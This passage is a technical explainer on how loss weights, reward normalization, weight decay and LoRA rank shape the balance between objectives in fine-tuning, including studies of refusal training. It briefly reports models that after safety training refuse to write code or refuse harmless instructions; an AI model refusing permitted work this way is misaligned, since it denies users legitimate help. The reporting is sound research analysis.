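Li and colleagues raise the related problem of noise. They treat each reward as the true quality of an answer plus a random error. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. In a group where true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the errors make up about 1% of the variance in rewards. In a group where that standard deviation is only 0.05, they make up 80%. Dividing by each group's standard deviation still gives both groups the same total influence. They conclude that dividing helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy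 and close together.

Ge and colleagues' experiments show more clearly that division hurts with noisy rewards than that it helps with reliable ones. With a learned reward model, which gives noisy scores, removing the division raised an 8B model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative-writing prompts. Removing it made little difference with mathematics problems that a program could mark as right or wrong. The evidence that division helps with reliable rewards comes mainly from their smaller model.

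Omitting the division also causes a problem when the loss contains terms outside the reward. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by how much their rewards varied. They found that the task gradient shrank with the variance, while the combined gradient of the KL penalty and a term that encourages varied outputs stayed the same size. When a prompt's answers score nearly alike, those two terms can supply most of the update. A developer who drops the division may therefore need to retune the KL coefficient, even if the reward weights don't change.

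## Weight decay as an objective whose strength the optimizer sets

Like the KL penalty, weight decay can keep its size while a reward's gradient shrinks. Most training runs use weight decay, which moves every trained parameter a small fraction of the way toward zero at each step. Developers usually list it with optimizer settings such as the learning rate rather than with their objectives, but it competes with the other losses for the same parameters. How strongly a given coefficient λ weights this objective depends on the optimizer, even more than it does for the coefficients on refusal and helpfulness.

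### Three updates and a doubled loss

Let g be the summed gradient of all the task losses. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. The gradient of this penalty is λθ, so SGD takes the step

θ ← θ − η(g + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg

For SGD, then, an L2 penalty and weight decay are the same thing. Adam with an L2 penalty keeps its usual update rule but computes both running averages from g + λθ. AdamW computes them from g alone and adds the decay afterwards:

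θ ← θ − η[m̂/(√v̂ + ε) + λθ]

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* and proved that no L2 coefficient reproduces the steps of decoupled decay unless the preconditioner scales all parameters equally.

If a developer doubles the coefficient on every task loss, SGD steps along 2g + λθ, so the penalty has half its former strength relative to the tasks. Adam with an L2 penalty receives the same sum. Because its step doesn't depend on the overall scale of its input, it behaves as if the gradient were g + (λ/2)θ, and the penalty's relative strength also halves. Under AdamW, the doubling cancels within Adam's part of the step and the decay term stays the same, so nothing changes apart from the small effect of ε. A developer who uses AdamW therefore cannot make the tasks outweigh the decay by raising all their coefficients together.

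Adam with an L2 penalty also shrinks some parameters much faster than others. Take two parameters, both equal to 1, with λ = 0.1 and task gradients that average zero but have typical sizes of 10 and 1. Adam divides the penalty's gradient by roughly those sizes, so the first parameter shrinks by about 0.01η per step and the second by about 0.1η. AdamW shrinks both by 0.1η. If training ran to convergence, this difference in speed would not move the stationary points, because Adam scales each parameter's penalty and task gradients by the same factor. If training stops early, parameters with large gradients end up less regularized.

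In the extreme case, a parameter receives no task gradient. The penalty is then the only term in Adam's averages, so λ cancels, just as a loss weight does in a single-task head, and the parameter moves toward zero by about η per step. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 2,000 steps, while AdamW with λ = 0.1 would shrink it by 0.2% over the same number of steps.

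Loshchilov and Hutter compared Adam with an L2 penalty to Adam with decoupled weight decay on image classification, and reported that decoupling reduced test error by about 15% in relative terms. Decoupling also made tuning easier. With SGD and an L2 penalty, the best settings of λ and the learning rate lay along a diagonal, so changing either one alone made the results worse.

Values of λ are directly comparable only under the same convention. Loshchilov and Hutter multiply the decay by the learning-rate schedule but not by the base learning rate, whereas the formulas above, like most current software, multiply it by the full learning rate. At a base rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a λ of 0.1 in the current convention corresponds to 3 × 10⁻⁵ in theirs.

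### The constraint behind AdamW

AdamW adds its decay outside the preconditioner, so the argument that preconditioners preserve stationary points doesn't cover it. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, worked out where it can end instead. They assume exact gradients over the full dataset, β₁ no larger than β₂, and learning rates that never rise and whose sum grows without limit. If AdamW converges under these conditions, it converges to a KKT point of the problem

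minimize L(θ) subject to |θₖ| ≤ 1/λ for every parameter k

At a KKT point, each parameter either has a zero gradient or is at its bound, where moving further outward would lower the loss. If the loss is convex, such a point minimizes the loss within the bounds.

Under a steady gradient, Adam moves a parameter away from zero by η per step, and weight decay moves it back by ηλ|θ|. These are equal when |θ| = 1/λ, which gives the bound.

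By this result, if no parameter reaches its bound, the weighted task gradients cancel at convergence, and the slope of the trade-off between objectives is still −w₁/w₂. With an L2 penalty, these gradients would sum to −λθ instead. In the noiseless theory, then, AdamW's decay does not trade off against the task objectives unless some parameter reaches its bound. With λ = 0.1, that bound is 10, far larger than most weights in a language model.

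Xie and Li tested the bound on a two-layer transformer, with λ set to 1 and 2. The largest parameter stayed near or below 1/λ when β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, and when the two were equal, but it exceeded 1/λ with the default values of 0.9 and 0.999. They attribute this to ηλ being larger than 1 − β₂ in that run. At a typical pretraining setting of η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, ηλ is 0.00003, so this failure is unlikely in practice.

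Gradient noise is a more serious limit. Xie and Li expect parameters not to reach 1/λ when noise is large, because the noise inflates √v̂ and weakens Adam's outward push. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *Cautious Weight Decay* that nobody has established that AdamW converges to the constrained solution.

With noise, a parameter stops drifting when its average gradient ḡ satisfies ḡ/√v̂ + λθ = 0, or

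ḡ + λ√v̂ θ = 0

This is the balance condition of an L2 penalty whose coefficient for each parameter is λ√v̂. Loshchilov and Hutter prove the corresponding equivalence for a fixed preconditioner. The effective weight of the decay therefore depends on how large and noisy the task gradients are. If the root-mean-square gradient is 10⁻⁵, a λ of 0.1 in AdamW acts like an L2 coefficient of 10⁻⁶.

A single parameter with the loss ½(θ − 1)² and λ = 0.1 shows how far apart the endpoints can be:

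| Optimizer | Average endpoint | Endpoint with the loss doubled |
|---|---|---|
| SGD or Adam with an L2 penalty | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| AdamW, exact gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AdamW, gradient noise of 20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the noise doubles along with the loss, so the balance does not change. Averaging over a batch four times as large would halve the noise and move the endpoint to 0.5. An objective with noisy gradients can therefore strengthen weight decay relative to every other objective that uses the same parameters, even if λ stays the same.

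### How much a run shrinks its weights

Without any task gradient, AdamW multiplies each parameter by 1 − ηλ at every step, so after T steps the fraction that remains is

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ ≈ exp(−ηλT)

If the learning rate varies, the sum of the learning rates replaces ηT. For λ = 0.1:

| Run | λ × sum of learning rates | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps at 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 95% |
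| 100,000 steps, cosine schedule from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to zero | 1.5 | 78% |

The first row resembles a long fine-tuning run, and the others resemble pretraining runs. These figures are for weight decay alone, with no gradients rebuilding the weights. In pretraining, gradients constantly rebuild the weights, so the weights don't vanish, but the contribution of any particular early update fades.

In the fine-tuning run, decay shrinks a weight of 0.02 by about 0.0002. A steady task gradient could move the same weight by up to 0.1, and steps in random directions would move it by about 0.001, so decay has a comparatively small effect. Consistent with this, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that tuning weight decay had a minimal and noisy effect on the fine-tuning loss. The researchers chose a value of 0.1, partly because other teams used similar values.

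The effect is easier to see in pretraining. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models and finds that more weight decay steadily narrows the gap between training loss and loss on new data, so decay works against memorizing the training set.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used the shrinkage formula to study how long a model remembers particular examples. They planted benchmark questions in the training data of a model with 124 million parameters, some of them 144 times, and then continued training on clean data. After about 100 further tokens per parameter, the model did no better on the planted questions than on new ones. In OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, four exposures to the questions raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, and 25,000 further training steps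 removed 87% of that gain.

The models forgot faster than decay alone would predict, presumably because later gradients also overwrite earlier ones. The fraction that survives decay is therefore a rough upper limit on how much a model retains. Bordt and colleagues apply this limit to published settings and estimate that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data from the beginning of its training. For the fine-tuning run in the table, the limit is 99%, so decay causes almost no forgetting. If a model loses its refusals in such a run, the task gradients are responsible, and lowering λ won't help much.

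### Toward zero or toward the original model

Weight decay pulls the trained parameters toward zero, and its effect on the model depends on the parameterization. In full fine-tuning, the trained parameters are the weights W themselves. Training starts at the original weights W₀, so decay initially pulls the model away from them. A KL penalty toward the original model opposes this pull.

With LoRA, the weights are W = W₀ + ABᵀ, and the optimizer trains only the thin matrices A and B. Weight decay pulls ABᵀ toward zero and so pulls W toward W₀, roughly the same direction as the KL penalty. Moving a training recipe from full fine-tuning to LoRA with the same λ therefore changes the decay's target from zero to W₀.

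Factoring a parameter also changes the form of the penalty. Suppose a single number x is written as x = ab, with an L2 penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) on the factors. For a given x, this penalty is smallest when |a| = |b| = √|x|, where it equals λ|x|, so the squared penalty on the factors becomes an absolute-value penalty on their product.

For matrices, the nuclear norm takes the place of the absolute value. Any matrix X is a sum of simple rank-one patterns, each multiplied by a nonnegative strength that mathematicians call a singular value. The rank counts the nonzero strengths, and the nuclear norm ‖X‖∗ adds them up. Write ‖A‖² for the sum of the squared entries of A. Then for any factors with ABᵀ = X,

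½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ ‖A‖‖B‖ ≥ ‖X‖∗

The first inequality holds because (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² is never negative, and the second is a form of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Both become equalities if A and B each take the square root of every singular value. Minimizing over the factors therefore gives

min over A, B of L(W₀ + ABᵀ) + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) = min over X of L(W₀ + X) + λ‖X‖∗

where X can have at most the rank that the adapter allows. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, use this equivalence to explain why LoRA tends to find good solutions that are small and low in rank.

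The nuclear norm, an absolute-value penalty on singular values, shrinks the changes from weak objectives by a larger proportion than those from strong ones. Suppose the main task needs a change of strength 1 in one pattern, refusal needs a change of strength 0.2 in another, and each loss is half the squared distance from its target. With λ = 0.2, a squared penalty on the full change leaves each objective with 83% of the change it needs. The nuclear-norm penalty subtracts 0.2 from both, leaving 0.8 for the main task and nothing for refusal. Doubling refusal's coefficient would halve the amount subtracted from its change, leaving 0.1. Below a certain coefficient, refusal has no effect on the finished weights.

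*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) derives the same cutoff for a two-layer linear network. Kim and colleagues measured how λ changes the highest rank of the best solution in two fine-tuning tasks. On SST-2, a sentiment classification task, this rank fell from 749 without decay to 107 at λ = 0.001 and 3 at λ = 0.01. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, it fell from 752 without decay to 12 at λ = 0.001 and 1 at λ = 0.005.

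These results describe minima, and short LoRA runs may stop long before they reach one. The equivalence requires balanced factors, with AᵀA = BᵀB, but LoRA starts with one factor random and the other at zero. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the imbalance shrinks exponentially under continuous gradient descent. The task gradients change AᵀA and BᵀB equally, so they cancel, and after T steps with learning rate η and weight decay λ, the imbalance is multiplied by about exp(−2ηλT). With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, 1,000 steps remove only 4% of the imbalance, and removing 95% would take about 75,000 steps. In a short run, the random factor stays close to its initial value, so the weight change depends almost linearly on the other factor, and decay acts more like an ordinary squared penalty. Adam's normalization alters these rates, though Kobayashi and colleagues also saw the imbalance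 vanish sooner with more decay under AdamW.

Decaying both factors also shrinks their product about twice as fast as the same λ would shrink a single matrix:

(1 − ηλ)A · (1 − ηλ)Bᵀ = (1 − ηλ)² ABᵀ ≈ (1 − 2ηλ) ABᵀ

*LoRA-Muon* (Cesista, Simal et al., 2026) corrects for this by multiplying each factor by √(1 − ηλ) and dividing its gradient step by the same number. The product then shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ, as a full matrix would, apart from a small error that disappears as the learning rate falls.

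Other adapters give decay yet another form. In *GPart* (Mandica, Brzozowski and colleagues, 2026), each trained number controls a random group of weights, scaled so that distances between settings of the trained numbers equal distances between the resulting weights. LoRA lacks this property, since equally large changes to its factors can produce weight changes of different sizes. An L2 penalty on GPart's numbers is therefore exactly a squared penalty on the distance from the original model:

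| Trained parameters | Target of the decay | Penalty on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Zero | (λ/2)‖W‖² |
| LoRA factors, once balanced | Original model | λ‖W − W₀‖∗ |
| GPart's group values | Original model | (λ/2)‖W − W₀‖² |

The formulas hold for SGD. Under AdamW, the gradient sizes of the trained parameters also enter, as they did above.

### Low-rank attention and decay that stops midway

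Ordinary transformers also contain products of matrices. An attention layer, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens, multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix, and a value matrix by an output matrix. Weight decay on the full model therefore implicitly penalizes the nuclear norm of those products.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and varied the decay separately in the attention and feed-forward layers. More decay in the attention layers clearly lowered the rank of the products. The table gives perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better:

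| Feed-forward λ | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Kobayashi and colleagues warn that low-rank attention can damage language models, but in this experiment the damage was slight and appeared only at 0.25. The usual value of 0.1 worked best for attention among the settings tested. Decay in the feed-forward layers had several times as much effect. A single λ for the whole network evidently penalizes some layers more than others, so the penalty on an objective that relies mainly on attention differs from the penalty on one that relies on feed-forward layers.

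They also found that the attention factors in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters were nearly balanced, as the theory predicts for a model trained with weight decay. This result doesn't show how much the lower rank affected the model's abilities.

Decay can still affect a model after the developer switches it off. In the example x = ab, the task gradient changes a² and b² by equal amounts, so their difference stays constant. Decay shrinks this difference, and under gradient descent nothing restores it later. The difference matters because x changes at a speed proportional to a² + b². With a = 1 and b = 0, x leaves zero at speed 1, but at only 0.14 if decay has first shrunk a to 0.37. Progress on an objective introduced after a stage with heavy decay may therefore be slow at first, although Adam would partly offset the slowdown.

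In *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025) developed a general theory of such lasting effects and tested what happens when decay stops. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA for 500 steps, switching decay off at step 200, and an image transformer for 300 passes through its data, switching decay off after 150. They tracked how far the matrix products concentrated in a few patterns by dividing the nuclear norm by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

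Heavy decay lowered this ratio, and it rose again after decay was switched off. As it rose, the models performed better than constant-decay models at the same ratio. For the image transformer, the advantage in validation accuracy was more than one percentage point. Because this comparison holds the ratio fixed, it doesn't establish that switching decay off beats the best constant setting. The simplest explanation is that early decay removed unneeded patterns, and the useful ones grew back to full strength once decay was off.

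### Corrections to decoupled decay

Chen and colleagues propose cautious weight decay to stop decay from competing with the losses. It shrinks a parameter only on steps where the optimizer is already moving it toward zero. They prove that, in the limit of very small steps, several optimizers with this rule settle only where the gradient of the original loss is zero. Among these points, decay steers the optimizer toward those with smaller parameters. In pretraining runs with 338 million to 2 billion parameters, the method generally lowered the final validation loss with no retuning of λ.

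With noisy gradients, weight decay should still compete somewhat with the loss. Near a balance point, the optimizer's steps change direction often, so decay stays active on nearly half of them. In the earlier example with a noise of 20, the parameter, whose target is 1, would settle at about 0.52, compared with 0.33 under AdamW.

Two other corrections concern the learning-rate schedule. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, studies layers followed by normalization, which rescales a layer's output to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights of such a layer by a constant has no effect on the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights and every gradient step lengthens them. Decay shortens them again. For SGD the two effects balance when 2ηλ‖θ‖² = η²‖g‖², or

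‖g‖/‖θ‖ = √(2λ/η)

A step then changes the weights by a fraction η‖g‖/‖θ‖ = √(2ηλ) of their length. In these layers, a larger λ means faster learning, and shrinking the weights does not directly change what the layer computes. All normalized layers approach the same fraction, so decay evens out how fast they learn, which could shift the balance between objectives that depend on different layers. Defazio derives a similar but more approximate result for AdamW. The result does not hold for Adam with an L2 penalty.

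When the learning rate falls near the end of a run, the formula makes the gradient grow relative to the weights. In a language model with 120 million parameters, the length of the gradient more than doubled. Defazio's remedy, AdamC, lowers λ in proportion to the learning rate:

λₜ = λ ηₜ/η_max

This keeps the target ratio constant. In a run of 200 billion tokens it removed most of the increase and gave a lower loss.

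Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, recommends the same proportionality but disputes the explanation. Chou trained an image transformer with a modified AdamW that cancels the lengthening from perpendicular steps. Accuracy was 77.15%, against 77.45% for ordinary AdamW, and the length of the weights hardly changed either. Chou assumes only that updates eventually become independent of the current weights, which gives

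‖θ‖² ≈ ηC/(2λ)

where C is the average squared length of an update. If each of Adam's updates is about 1 per parameter, then η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1 imply a typical weight of about 0.04, hundreds of times smaller than Xie and Li's bound of 10. The formula also explains why the proportional rule stabilizes the weights, since λ and η then fall together and their ratio stays the same.

The corrected rule produces less decay overall for the same nominal λ. In the pretraining run with a cosine schedule, total shrinkage falls from 78% to 68%, so early updates keep more of their influence.

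## Low-rank adapters and which objectives the update can hold

With LoRA, weight decay pulls a model back toward its original weights. Regardless of decay, the adapter's rank limits how many independent patterns it can use to change a weight matrix, so objectives that share an adapter may have to compete for those patterns.

### The update and its first step

With its usual scaling factor, LoRA's formula for a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns is

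W = W₀ + (α/r)ABᵀ

A is an m × r matrix, B is n × r, r is the rank, and α is a constant the developer chooses. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Let G₁ and G₂ be the gradients of two losses with respect to W, arranged as matrices, and let G = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂. If we leave out the scaling α/r, the chain rule gives a gradient of GB for A and GᵀA for B. Each factor's gradient therefore depends on the other factor. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows this for products of weight matrices in general.

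Training usually starts with A at zero and B random, so that the adapted model begins identical to the original. The gradient GᵀA is then zero, so B stays put and only A moves. After one step of gradient descent,

ΔW = −ηGBBᵀ = −η(w₁G₁BBᵀ + w₂G₂BBᵀ)

Full training would give the step −ηG. The extra matrix BBᵀ removes every part of the gradient that lies outside B's r directions. If G₁B is zero, the step does not change L₁ to first order, however large w₁ is.

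A random B favors no objective on average, but a particular draw can favor one. If an objective's gradient is rank-one, the share of its squared length that survives varies between draws with a relative standard deviation of √(2/r), which is 141% at rank 1 and 50% at rank 8. This variation mostly averages out over a whole model. With rank-1 adapters on 144 equally important matrices, the relative standard deviation falls to about 12%.

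B also starts to move at the second step. If G stays constant, that step turns B into (I + η²GᵀG)B, which stretches B toward the strongest pattern in the weighted gradient. An objective with a large weighted gradient therefore takes up a growing share of the adapter early in training.

Adam's first step replaces each entry of GB with its sign. A then has m·r entries of size η, and the length of ΔW is proportional to (α/r)·√r, or α/√r. Raising the rank therefore shortens the first step if α stays fixed and lengthens it if α rises in proportion to r. Experiments that vary the rank usually also vary the size of the update.

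### Two objectives and one rank

Let X be the change to a 2-by-2 weight matrix, with rows x₁ and x₂, and let

L₁ = ½‖x₁ − (3, 0)‖² and L₂ = ½‖x₂ − (0, 2)‖²

L₁ depends only on the top row and L₂ only on the bottom row. Full training brings both losses to zero for any positive weights on them by reaching the matrix with 3 and 2 on its diagonal, which has rank 2. A rank-1 adapter can produce only matrices whose rows are multiples of a single vector, so it cannot match both targets.

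To find the best it can do, multiply the top row by √w₁ and the bottom row by √w₂. This leaves the rank unchanged and turns the weighted loss into half the squared distance from a matrix with 3√w₁ and 2√w₂ on its diagonal. By a classical theorem that Balzano and colleagues restate, the nearest rank-1 matrix keeps the largest singular value and drops the rest. The adapter therefore fits L₁ perfectly and leaves L₂ untouched if 9w₁ > 4w₂, and does the opposite if 9w₁ < 4w₂:

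| w₁ : w₂ | Rank-1 adapter: L₁, L₂ | Full training: L₁, L₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0.1 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 1 : 2.2 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 1 : 2.3 | 4.5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 : 10 | 4.5, 0 | 0, 0 |

The solution that minimizes the weighted sum jumps from minimizing L₁ to minimizing L₂ when w₂ passes 9/4 of w₁. Compromises exist, such as the rank-1 matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1, 1), which gives L₁ = 2.25 and L₂ = 1. But the best compromises all lie on a straight line between the two extremes, the borderline case between a convex and a concave front, so none of them is the unique minimum of any weighted sum.

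The length of the run can also change which objective the adapter ends up satisfying, even when the weights are the same. At the start, the weighted gradients have sizes 3w₁ and 2w₂, so from a very small initialization, gradient descent builds up the change for L₂ faster once w₂ exceeds 1.5w₁. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the adapter fits L₂ first, although the best solution fits L₁. The point where it fits L₂ is a saddle, which the adapter eventually leaves, but the change for L₁ grows there at a rate of only 0.16, compared with 4 for L₂ at the start.

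A rank-2 adapter could satisfy both losses. How much spare rank guarantees that training finds the best solution is the subject of Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*. They study an adapter on one matrix with weight decay on its factors. Let r⋆ be the rank of the best solution and κ the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss along low-rank changes. Their condition for having no bad local minima then simplifies to

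r/r⋆ > (κ − 1)²

Unequal loss weights can raise κ. If two equally curved losses act on separate rows with weights of 1 and 0.2, κ is 5 and the guarantee requires an adapter rank more than sixteen times the rank of the solution. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and κ is very large when a loss has nearly flat directions, so the theorem offers little assurance either way for large models.

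In the 2-by-2 example, the rank limit changes the Pareto front from a single point where both losses are zero to a line. An adapter might instead leave the front unchanged and affect only where training stops. These two effects are easy to confuse in experiments. If a LoRA model is more capable but less safe than one trained with full fine-tuning, a shorter full fine-tuning run might have given the same result, in which case LoRA has only changed the balance. To improve the trade-off curve, LoRA has to do better on one measure without doing worse on the other, preferably in comparison with several settings of full fine-tuning.

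### When tasks crowd each other out

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, extends the argument to many tasks with information theory. A rank-r adapter reads its input through r numbers, the entries of Bᵀx. Call them Z, and suppose they can carry at most C bits of information about the input. For tasks with correct answers Y₁ to Y_T, Khan proves that

Σₜ I(Z; Yₜ) ≤ C + TC

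Here I(Z; Yₜ) is the information that Z carries about the answers to task t, and TC, the total correlation, measures how much the tasks' answers overlap. Two identical yes-or-no tasks with even odds have a total correlation of one bit, so one bit of capacity is enough for both, while two unrelated ones need two bits. If each of T unrelated tasks needs b bits, the adapter needs a capacity of at least Tb bits, and adding tasks to a full adapter must reduce the information it holds about some of the others.

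By this reasoning, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that resemble them should take little extra capacity to fit in one adapter, because both depend on the same judgment about the request. Refusal and arithmetic should take more, because they have much less in common. But the bound applies only to changes made through the adapter, and the frozen weights already hold most of what a model needs for arithmetic.

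Khan also proves that splitting tasks into groups, with an adapter each, helps exactly when it removes more interference than it loses in overlap between the groups. Khan tested this on BERT, a small language model, giving shared and separate adapters the same total rank. On twelve emotion labels at a total rank of 8, adapters for groups of similar labels scored 0.82 and a single shared adapter scored 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. On eight language-understanding tasks, also at rank 8, one adapter per task averaged 0.720 and a shared adapter averaged 0.712.

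Limited capacity does not explain these gaps well. On the eight tasks, the shared adapter scored 0.712 at rank 2 and 0.715 at rank 64. On the emotion labels, its score fell from 0.744 at rank 4 to 0.682 at rank 32. Khan expects a shared adapter to saturate early because capacity grows slowly with rank, which could account for the flat scores but not for the drop. Interference during training seems a likelier cause. With one adapter per task, each loss also has its own parameters, where Adam cancels the loss's weight and scale. The scores are averages over tasks, so they don't show whether gains on some tasks made others worse.

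### Refusal training of reasoning models

Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at reasoning, a loss that some researchers call the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether LoRA avoids it. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, all of which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Each training example paired a harmful request with a one-sentence thought about not answering, followed by a refusal. No example exercised reasoning, so reasoning had a nominal weight of zero, but how much of it the models kept depended on the training method.

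Full training ran for five passes through the data. LoRA ran for ten, with rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward layers only. After each pass, Xue and Mirzasoleiman used another model to judge safety on two sets of harmful questions, and they measured accuracy on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and two programming tests.

Full training made all three models much safer and clearly worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept accuracy close to the original. The 14B model dropped slightly in programming and the 8B model in mathematics, while the 7B model improved on all the tasks. The fully trained models often refused to write code at all, so part of their decline came from unwillingness rather than lost skill. The researchers removed a standard opening line from the programming tests because it would have forced the models to answer and hidden these refusals.

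The comparison includes a checkpoint from every pass, so it is evidence that LoRA has a better trade-off curve, not only a different stopping point. That evidence is weakened because LoRA had twice as many checkpoints and both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is high for full training. A fully trained model could have reached a good compromise before the end of the first pass, and a run at a lower learning rate might have found it.

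Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the rank on the 14B model, comparing the best checkpoints at each rank. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off in mathematics and one close to the best in science. The choice of layers and modules also affected the results. They conclude that refusal needs only a very small change, in line with earlier findings that one direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses. However, if α stayed at 16, the value used in their runs, throughout the sweep, the multiplier α/r fell from 16 at rank 1 to 4 at rank 4, so the higher ranks also had weaker updates. The mathematics test, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so small differences are unreliable.

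Full training, by contrast, changed the 14B model's weights in many directions. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so a change spread equally over k directions has a stable rank of k. For most layers, the stable rank of the change was between about 40 and 100. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that these extra directions caused the damage.

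### How excess rank could erase an ability

Their theory makes this suspicion precise for linear regression. A matrix W₀ solves a base task, which stands for reasoning. Training then minimizes the loss of a new task, which stands for refusal and whose useful inputs lie in separate directions. If Θ is the ideal matrix for the new task and P keeps only its useful input directions, its loss is

L = s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖(I − P)W‖²

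where s is the size of the useful inputs and σ the much smaller size of the noise in all other directions. Weights that read only noise add a little error, so the loss favors removing them, and they include everything the base task needs. At convergence, full training has fitted the new task perfectly and forgotten the base task.

A rank-r adapter can make only r changes. It spends some of them on fitting Θ and the rest on erasing the strongest patterns in W₀, in whatever split makes the loss smallest. This is the competition from the 2-by-2 example, with s² and σ² as the weights. As long as s is large enough compared with σ, fitting comes first. Write r_f for the rank of Θ, C for the loss of a model that always predicts zero, and d for the stable rank of the base task's solution. Apart from a vanishing term, the loss on the base task is then at most

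C(r − r_f)/d

Ten unneeded ranks add at most a tenth of C to the loss when d = 100, but could add all of C when d = 10. An adapter whose rank is too small cannot fit the new task. In simulations with a simple new task, no rank gave low losses on both tasks when d was 1.2, but a narrow range of ranks did when d was 15.5, and a wide range did when d was 118.5.

The contrast with full training depends on training to convergence. If σ is a tenth of s, gradient descent erases the base task a hundred times more slowly than it learns the new one. A full run that stops once the new task's weights are within 1% of their targets shrinks the base task's weights by only 4.5%, which raises the base loss to about 0.2% of C. Mixing in examples of the base task would also protect it, because the two tasks use different directions and full training could fit both at almost any positive weights. The theorem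 therefore applies to an objective that the developer left out of the sum.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman predicted that LoRA would do worse if the ability at risk were simpler than reasoning. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to refuse, and measured its ability on three short reading and inference tests. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and ability. They argue that this supports the theory because following instructions is probably a lower-dimensional skill. But they did not measure its dimension, and this model was far smaller than the others.

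### Safety data alone against mixed data

Another study from 2025 makes the explanation harder to accept, because LoRA worked well there on chat models. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 4,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, paired with safe responses. They also ran the comparison that the regression theory calls for, full training on those examples plus 12,000 general ones. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on one jailbreak test, a conversation score out of 10, and accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics:

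| Model and training | Attacks that succeed | Conversation | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 40.1% | 7.65 | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.64 | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full, mixed data | 16.3% | 6.80 | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8% | 7.64 | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 18.3% | 7.43 | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.06 | 9.3% | 32.6% |
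| Full, mixed data | 15.3% | 7.10 | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 7.31 | 53.5% | 45.6% |

Llama scored 9.3% on a four-way multiple-choice test, well below chance, so it had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Mou and colleagues found on inspection that such models often refused harmless instructions.

LoRA gave less safety and more ability than full training on the same safety data, which could mean that it only shifted the balance between the two. The comparison with full training on a mix of safety and general data gives stronger evidence. On the 7B Qwen model, LoRA did better on all three safety tests and all four ability tests. On the other three models, it was safer but did worse on one or two ability tests, such as general knowledge for Llama. This is good evidence of a better tradeoff for Qwen 7B and suggestive evidence for the others, though only one mixture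 was compared. In separate full-training runs with 4,000 to 20,000 general examples, more general data preserved more ability but gave less safety.

LoRA's advantage did not carry over to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On Qwen 7B with safety data alone, attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time after LoRA and 16.0% after full training, and mathematics scores were 71.6% and 66.4% respectively. LoRA mainly shifted the balance from safety towards mathematics. Full training on mixed pairs gave results similar to LoRA's, but the model was safer on two of the three tests and slightly worse at mathematics.

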